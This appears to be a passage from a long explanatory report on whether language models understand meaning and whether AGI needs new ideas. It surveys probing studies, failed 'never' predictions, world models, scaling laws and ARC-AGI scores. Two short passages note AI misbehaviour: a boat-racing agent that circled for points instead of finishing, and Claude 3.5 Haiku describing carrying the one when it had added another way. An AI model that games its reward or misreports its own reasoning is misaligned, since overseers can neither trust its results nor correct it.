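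Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus must fail. Astronomers had an advantage because they already knew they were looking at objects in the sky. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues studied a learner that can check whether two expressions are equivalent, and proved results that support each side. The learner can reproduce the effects of knowing the meanings if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. But if values depend on context, as those of variables in a computer program do, there are languages for which no algorithm can do this.

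Even a perfect octopus might not fully understand some words. Suppose two worlds were mirror images of each other, and their inhabitants used "left" and "right" with opposite meanings. Both worlds would send exactly the same messages, so the octopus could not tell which one it was listening to. On Bender and Koller's definition, it would not fully know what "left" means. But its replies would be equally good in both worlds, so this gap would never affect what it did.

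Bender still holds that chatbots do not understand, and she argued this in a public debate in 2025. She now spends much of her time criticising the AI industry. She told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies and has mostly served as a sales term. Both claims about the term could be true even if language models understood the words they produce.

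### Do models build a picture of the world?

Researchers can look inside a network to see whether it has learned anything about the process that produced its data. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no rules or description of a board. The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another model on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That model still predicted legal moves in the excluded games about 99.98% of the time.

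The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts a particular fact from another network's internal activity. The probe identified whether each square was empty, black or white from the Othello model's activity, with an error rate of about 2%, compared with 26% for an untrained model. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to change the colour of a disc on the model's internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model used its internal board to choose moves, although later researchers found that it kept track of the board with a large collection of local rules of thumb.

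A 2024 study of street directions had a less encouraging result. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn routes between places in New York. The models gave legal turns almost every time and nearly always reached the destination. The researchers then checked whether the models had learned the street map. If they had, they would allow exactly the same next turns after any two routes ending at the same junction, and usually different turns after routes ending at different junctions. The models often failed this test. When the researchers drew the map that one model's answers implied, it had streets that did not exist and some that would have had to pass over others.

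The faulty map also made the model worse at handling detours. When the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of the turns, one model's success rate fell from 99% to about two-thirds. Models trained on random routes through the city coped much better than those trained on the shortest routes, which contain little information about the streets they avoid. The researchers found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games had a coherent internal representation of the board and one trained on championship games did not.

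A 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues resembles Guerzhoy's comparison with astronomy. They trained a model to predict simulated planetary orbits, which it did very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The formula that best matched the model's predictions looked nothing like this, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Like the old astronomy of circles upon circles, the model predicted orbits well without the simpler theory.

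Large commercial models show a similar mixture. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model worked out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. Asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers worked for the company that sells the model, and they said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

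### Which arguments can experiments test?

Experiments on behaviour cannot refute Searle's argument, because he assumes the room answers perfectly. Nor can they refute Bender and Koller's claim that a model cannot, even in principle, learn meaning from form alone. In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy separates this claim from their prediction that a model without any connection to the world will write inaccurately about it. Experiments can test that prediction, and the part about arithmetic was wrong. He also notes that Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn meaning from text paired with images, or from code paired with its results. Their argument therefore hardly applies to many of the systems now on sale.

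In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and argues that scaling alone cannot meet them all. One is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and something other than more symbols. He includes a requirement only if a system without it would fail at a substantial range of tasks, and he names benchmarks and results that would prove five of his predictions wrong. He also accepts that some of the requirements may be less fundamental than he thinks.

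Dreyfus and Fjelland also make predictions about behaviour, but the failures they expected have been hard to find in language. The New York study suggests looking at how machines handle surprises, since its models looked competent until something unusual blocked the route. Physical work involves many such surprises, and companies that train world models on video and robot data are trying to prepare machines for them. If those machines learned to do a plumber's job in unfamiliar houses, Dreyfus would have been wrong about the need for a human body. A critic could still say that the machines understood nothing about plumbing, but that would be no reason to expect them to do the job badly.

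## How have claims that machines would never do something fared?

Many critics of AI have claimed that machines would never do a particular thing. Such claims are easier to test than general arguments about bodies or minds, as long as people agree on what the critic said, but several of the most famous examples are misquotations.

### Lovelace on originality

In the 1830s Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace translated an article about it in 1843 and added long notes. In the last note she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

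Turing treated this as an objection to thinking machines in general, but Lovelace was writing about one machine, and she introduced the remark as a warning against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. The encyclopaedia article *Note G* quotes her suggestion that it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She also thought people could feed it arbitrary formulas and get results they would never have thought of looking for. She accepted that a machine could produce something new, but denied that it could take the initiative or anticipate mathematical truths.

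Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that a person's original work might also have grown out of teaching. His more important reply was that machines might learn. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol that astonished professional players. Its own network estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. The programmers had not ordered the move and could not have found it themselves, but they had ordered the program to learn. Lovelace's sentence is still true of AlphaGo, but it no longer limits what a machine can come up with once people know how to order the machine to learn.

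Guerzhoy reads Ada Lovelace's remark as a claim that no Turing machine can produce certain outputs, which is stronger than what she wrote. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test closer to her meaning. A machine passes if it repeatedly produces something original and its designers cannot explain how. Developers of language models often cannot explain a particular output, but it is debatable whether this shows originality or just complexity, so the test has not settled the argument.

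### Dreyfus loses to Mac Hack

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the existing chess programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He mentioned that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon's program in 35 moves in 1960.

Other writers soon made Dreyfus's claims stronger than they were. A magazine item of the time, reposted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years*, summed up his paper as showing that computers "can't, and won't" do what Simon predicted. *MacHack Attack*, an article on a chess website, says Dreyfus asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, though he had reported only that one child beat one program.

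In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recounts that the newsletter SIGART printed the game with a single comment, the phrase about amateur chess from Dreyfus's paper. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not a prediction.

He was right about that sentence, though even the fact is disputable. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits an earlier MIT program with beating amateurs by 1962. Whether it did depends on what counts as an amateur. Dreyfus called himself a "rank amateur", but in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), a chess coach judges that he was simply a beginner.

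But Dreyfus did make a prediction in the same paper. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and wrote that significant developments in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He put chess in one of those two, and checkers in an area that ordinary computers could handle. Papert objected that the games differed only in degree. He took 7 legal moves per turn as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. Looking six moves ahead then means considering about 118,000 sequences (7⁶) in checkers and 729 million (30⁶) in chess. A computer that can consider 729 million sequences can look about ten moves ahead in checkers. Chess needs a faster computer or a better way of discarding bad moves, but these numbers do not show that it needs a new kind of machine.

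Dreyfus went further after losing to the chess program Mac Hack. In his 1972 book he wrote that the program seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. By 1983 a program had earned the title of master, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion, thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

### Hofstadter, Deep Blue and the "AI effect"

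In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that there would never be chess programs that could beat everyone. Programs might one day do so, he thought, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The wiki entry *Douglas Hofstadter* presents this as a prediction about beating a grandmaster, which is a lower bar, and omits that Hofstadter labelled his answer a speculation.

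As Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine* (2007), IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter had changed his mind the year before, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping your wings.

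People in the field call this kind of revision the "AI effect". Once a machine can do a task, the task stops counting as a sign of intelligence. The best-known version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler said he had actually said that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Hofstadter's revision was correct, even though the AI effect sounds like cheating. Suppose someone argues that chess requires general intelligence and that computers lack it, so they will never be the best at chess. Deep Blue's victory means that one of the two premises is false. Deep Blue couldn't even play checkers, so the first must be false, and chess was a poor test of general intelligence. But someone who has made this mistake once should be less confident the next time they feel that a task requires general intelligence.

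This defence works less well for language models. In *Why Marcus Is Wrong About AI*, Miessler (2025) asks why picking out the main trends in ten reports required intelligence in 2021 but no longer does now that AI can do it. He is answering the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who by Miessler's account counts only novel discovery as intelligence. That definition would also exclude most of what doctors and lawyers do. A sceptic also cannot dismiss a chatbot as a single-purpose machine, as Hofstadter could with Deep Blue, because the same system summarises reports, writes programs and plays some chess.

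Hofstadter found the chatbots disturbing. In 2022 he published examples of GPT-3 answering nonsense questions as if they made sense. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it replied that this happened in October 2016. A year later, in an interview that Kim published as the podcast *Doug Hofstadter*, he said it was misleading to call everything a chatbot produces meaningless. He thought that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently over a long time, and that chatbots' words increasingly did. He still had examples of failure, such as a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1.

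The forum post *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes Hofstadter as saying that progress had been "so unexpected that it has caught me off guard". His change of mind was less sudden than this suggests. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had been voicing similar fears in private since at least 2014, while criticising the models in public.

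### LeCun's table and Chomsky's sentence

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that some knowledge is too obvious for anyone to write down. His example was that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so even "your GPT-5000 or whatever" would never learn it from text. Within about a year users were posting correct answers about the table from ChatGPT, whose first model had learned from text and computer code without any images.

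LeCun's premise was mistaken. Physics textbooks discuss this situation, because the object moves with the table only while the table's acceleration is at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between them and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.4, the object slides when the table accelerates at more than about 3.9 metres per second squared. A model can also combine facts from different texts, so it doesn't need a text that describes the exact case.

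LeCun kept his broader view that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. In 2023 he posed a puzzle about seven gears arranged in a ring, each meshing with its two neighbours, and asked which way one would turn if another turned clockwise. None can move, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears. GPT-4's answers varied with the wording of the request, which is evidence that it was unreliable, but LeCun had claimed in 2022 that such a model would never learn at all.

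The linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, made a more cautious prediction in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, in a passage Guerzhoy quotes. The three argued that because chatbots cannot explain English syntax, they "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John refuses to talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and published answers that gave the right meaning. The words "may well" make this less of a blunder than people often suggest, but the example was supposed to illustrate a basic limitation and did not. Bender and Koller's arithmetic example had failed in the same way three years earlier.

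The article also claimed that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, their success with English would reveal little about how people learn it. Researchers could test this claim properly, and in 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it that no human community would speak. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, so the claim of "equal facility" looks wrong. Later studies covering more languages found a less clear separation, so the languages that are hard for models may not be the same ones that are impossible for people.

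### Gary Marcus's dated predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has made many predictions that others can check. His most mocked claim is the title of a March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Guerzhoy finds two possible arguments in it: that current networks cannot represent the symbolic reasoning that language requires, and that such reasoning would be intractable for any network. Marcus has said he meant that certain problems, such as false statements and poor reasoning, would remain, not that progress would stop.

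His individual examples have not lasted. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander went back to questions that Marcus had used to embarrass older models and found that newer ones answered most of them. Marcus's more general predictions did better. In December 2022, about three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, he listed what he expected from it. Four of his predictions were these:

| Marcus's prediction about GPT-4 | Outcome |
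|---|---|
| Its reasoning would still be unreliable | Correct. OpenAI acknowledged reasoning errors when it released the model |
| It would often state falsehoods fluently | Correct. OpenAI acknowledged this too |
| Developers could not reliably connect its output to other programs | Partly correct at first, but OpenAI added a feature for this in June 2023, and today's agents depend on such connections |
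| It would not be AGI | Correct by most definitions |

In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several more models at GPT-4's level and price wars, but no robust solution to models making false statements and no massive advance. The first three predictions came true. The last is arguable, because that autumn OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which did much better at mathematics and programming.

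The prediction about false statements has held up for years, and the way models are scored partly explains why. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, pointed out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. The problem therefore looks hard to fix but not inevitable, since developers can change how they score answers.

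Some of Marcus's predictions are still open. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029, and with it he listed five things that AI would not be able to do by then:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by someone who is not an expert
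- turn arbitrary written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

Musk did not take the bet. The cook is probably Marcus's safest item, because it requires a robot.

### Driving, housework and Moravec's paradox

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would find very hard to take over. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. For a long time they seemed to be right. Carmakers and technology companies repeatedly promised driverless cars that did not arrive, and in 2019 Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. But in 2020 Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area, and it has since expanded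 to other American cities. Its engineers never discovered the full set of rules and instead relied heavily on networks trained on examples, along with detailed maps and several kinds of sensor.

Household robots have taken longer still. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not exist even as a laboratory demonstration before 2026, and would not be affordable before 2035. When the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

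Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had described the general pattern in 1988. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly developed and we don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

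A newer explanation for Moravec's paradox is a shortage of data. People have put vast amounts of writing on the internet, but nobody has recorded nearly as much data on the forces in their fingers while folding laundry. If this shortage is the main problem, companies can collect more data, and the paradox will fade. The pattern also has exceptions. Computers now recognise objects in photographs very well, a task Moravec would have considered difficult for them. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the contrast may look sharper than it is.

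### The bias in lists of failed predictions

Enthusiasts' collections of failed sceptical predictions are biased, as are sceptics' collections of failed AGI forecasts. Engineers can refute a "never" claim, but nobody can confirm one, as with Landgrebe and Smith's thesis. If critics make 100 such claims and engineers refute ten in twenty years, a list of settled cases will show ten failures out of ten, although 90 claims still stand. Bar-Hillel's doubts about machine translation, for example, held for decades, but few people cite them as a success.

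The list still shows how the claims failed. Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. Levy and Murnane could not imagine the rules for a left turn, and LeCun could not think of a text that explained the table. Such critics were often right about the method they had in mind, but engineers used another one, or the machine got the information from a source the critics had not considered. Being unable to see how a machine could do something is therefore weak evidence that no machine will, though it may be a fair guide to the next few years. An argument that identifies a definite obstacle is stronger, and Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer perceptrons, for example, still holds.

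Other sceptical claims can't be tested against the record because they predict nothing observable. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull also wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking, and that ChatGPT is "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". Guerzhoy points out that this could mean that no chatbot will ever produce answers that look like moral reasoning, which a test could refute. He thinks the more charitable reading is that nothing a chatbot produces is moral thinking, and no answer from a chatbot could count against that.

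Predictions with specific dates avoid both problems, since they can turn out right as well as wrong. Brooks has scored his own list of them every January since 2018 and intends to continue until 2050.

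## If something is missing from today's systems, can it be built?

Some researchers think today's AI systems lack something important that people could discover and build. Several of them have left large companies to try. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, according to Transformer. There are several candidates for what is missing, and some of their backers want to replace language models altogether.

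### World models

LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model. He left Meta in 2025, and his startup AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion without any plans to earn revenue. His design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the flutter of each leaf on a tree, which is impossible to get right. JEPA converts what it sees into a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predicts the next summary instead. Training reduces

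‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the system has seen so far, y is what comes next, E is a network that summarises a scene, and P is a network that predicts the second summary from the first. E can leave out the leaves and keep the tree. It could also make every summary identical, which would be easy to predict but useless, so researchers add safeguards against this.

In 2025 Meta's researchers trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given a picture of a goal, the system predicts the results of possible movements and picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot using it could move objects that were not in its training data.

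Other companies build world models that generate scenes. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a place that a software agent can explore for a few minutes. The startup World Labs says such models, including its own, show what a viewer would see, "not what is", so a city that looks flawless from above may not make sense at street level. The head of another startup, Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. Improving them will take far more data, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is much harder to find than text. Some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

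Language models may also acquire world models without anyone designing them, although the Othello and street-map studies gave mixed evidence about how good these are.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver think machines should learn mainly from their own experience, not from human text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. One method, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, keeps an estimate V of the future reward from each situation and corrects it after every step:

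V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the old situation, s′ is the new one and r is the reward for the step. The constant γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. If a chess position has a high estimate but leads to one with a low estimate, the first estimate falls before the game is over. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way.

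Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, by playing against itself. In 2026 Silver raised over $1 billion for a startup, Ineffable Intelligence, to extend this approach.

Chess has a clear reward because every game has a result, but a reward for running a hospital well is much harder to define. OpenAI researchers once trained a system on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Developers of language models already use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Silver wants reinforcement learning to produce a system's intelligence, not just refine what the system has learned from people.

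### Learning from little data, and continuing to learn

People need much less practice than machines. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. Teenagers need less practice partly because they have already spent years watching things move, with brains that evolved to do so.

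Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalisation a fundamental weakness of today's models. In a 2025 interview he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. He expected a student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career. He said he had ideas about what was missing but would not discuss them.

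The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a system that writes a short program to solve each new problem, stores the useful parts in a library and reuses them later. His lab, NDEA, is trying to build one, according to The Decoder.

Language models also stop learning when their training ends. Training a model further on new material can overwrite old knowledge, because the same parameters store both. A network can even lose its ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. In one test, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented most of this loss, which suggests at least part of the problem can be fixed.

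### Symbols and rules

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, such as the variables in a computer program. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he then gave it odd numbers, its answers still ended in 0. A programmer could instead use a variable and write "output = x", which works for every number.

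Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however tightly it is woven. He argues that a model with fixed parameters cannot produce truly new ideas by itself, and that it needs a graph of concepts it can keep changing. His startup, Unreasonable Labs, says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet that resembles a butterfly's wing. But a journalist at the publication Transformer and her editor got similar designs from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing such structures for decades.

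### Deutsch on creativity

David Deutsch, whose physical version of the Church-Turing thesis implies that a machine could think, believes that AGI is possible but that nobody yet knows how to program it. In a 2012 Aeon essay, he argued that programmers first need to explain creativity, by which he means the ability to invent new explanations. He denies that explanations come from extending patterns. For example, every calendar he had seen for decades showed a year beginning with 19, but he wasn't surprised when 2000 arrived, because he understood how calendars work. He thought AGI might need only one more idea, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

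One problem with this argument is that evolution produced creative people without anyone understanding creativity, so a training process might also produce creativity that its developers don't understand. The calendar example is also weaker than it seems, because a learner that had seen other numbers would have good reason to prefer "add one each year" to "years begin with 19", even though both fit the old calendars.

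OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. Deutsch could answer that people chose the problem, and that finding good problems is part of creativity.

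### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton also wrote "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the best-known argument against designing human knowledge into machines. He observed that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power eventually worked better. Those methods were search in chess and learning from data in speech recognition and computer vision.

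People often cite Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of language models, but Sutton is sceptical of them. The essay ends by calling for machines that can make discoveries as people do, instead of ones that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing is arguably a machine of the second kind.

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that networks broadly like today's will become generally intelligent if developers use enough parameters, data and computation. Its supporters point out that larger models make smaller prediction errors in a regular way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

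L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The loss can never fall below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for systems of cooperating agents, treats these diminishing returns as an inevitable bottleneck. The formula does not establish that, because a small fall in loss may come from the few tokens that matter most, such as the answer to a calculation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether scaling will keep improving models from the question of whether those improvements lead to general intelligence.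 The formula helps answer only the first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also questions whether money and natural resources can keep growing enough to sustain the scaling.

Some abilities that seemed to need a new design have come from scale. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test based on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A reader needs common sense to know that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". By 2019 language models with some extra training on such sentences answered over 90% correctly. The models might have acquired common sense, or the test might have required less of it than its inventors thought.

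Further training with rewards, not just bigger networks, improved step-by-step reasoning. The models still used the same basic design, so supporters of scaling count this as a success for their side. But the training method was also a new idea, which many sceptics had said was needed.

### Surveys of researchers

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), respondents rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Over 60% also thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. The first question covered all current approaches, not only language models. Someone who expects a modest new idea to be enough could also have answered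 "unlikely".

The survey had 475 participants, two-thirds of them academics, but participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and embodiment (AAAI, 2025). If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 110 people.

Experts have also found it hard to predict which approach would work. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a 2012–2013 survey that asked which approaches would probably contribute most to human-level AI and allowed several answers. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks with 40%, and 33% chose methods that were still completely unknown. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked a question similar to the AAAI's and found less doubt, but the samples and wording differed, so the difference does not show that opinion has changed.

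### ARC-AGI as a test case

Chollet built a benchmark to test for one of these missing abilities. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a system can become very good at a task through extensive practice alone. His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, therefore uses unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

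Version 3 came out in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal.

| Version | Human result | Early AI scores | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 98.5% |
| 2 (2025) | At least two testers solved each puzzle | Below 10% | 95.8% |
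| 3 (2026) | Testers solved every game | Below 1% | 100% |

The human results for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the latest AI scores come from *Results*, a page run by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on version 3's public games, so the human results do not mean that an average person would solve every task.

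That figure is low partly because the score for each level depends on the number of actions:

score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1

Here a is the number of actions the player took. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. If that person needed 10 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 25%, and one who takes 100 scores 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a player solved the level but took many more actions.

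Progress on version 1 was slow until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Scores on version 3 rose much faster. At its launch in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although ARC Prize's revised figures in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Chollet had expected the benchmark to last about a year and warned that scores would rise quickly if companies targeted it.

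### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on version 3 with a different harness, the software that passes information between a game and a model. The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember:

- **Standard harness:** the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Every company's model gets the same simple interface.
- **Provider Adapter harness:** the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, the software condenses it.

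OpenAI had complained in July that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and condensing the record.

Memory made more difference to Astra than extra thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off. It also notes that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in that harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard harness, the like-for-like rise was from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

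Giving a model a better memory is fair, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Researchers had already found that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

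The result also bears on continual learning. Astra learned each game by keeping a record of what it had discovered, without changing its parameters. That was enough for a short game, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether it would be enough for a job that takes people several years to learn.

### Chollet's reading of the results

In a 2024 interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His reasons were that companies had stopped publishing their best research and that language models had drawn attention away from other ideas. In a 2025 talk, he still held that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*).

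His view leaves room for progress by other means. ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs", but maintained that AGI needed further new ideas. When version 3 of its test came out in 2026, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*), and scores rose rapidly within months.

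ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed, accepts that Astra made a major advance. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. But the paper does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard for AGI after seeing Astra's results.

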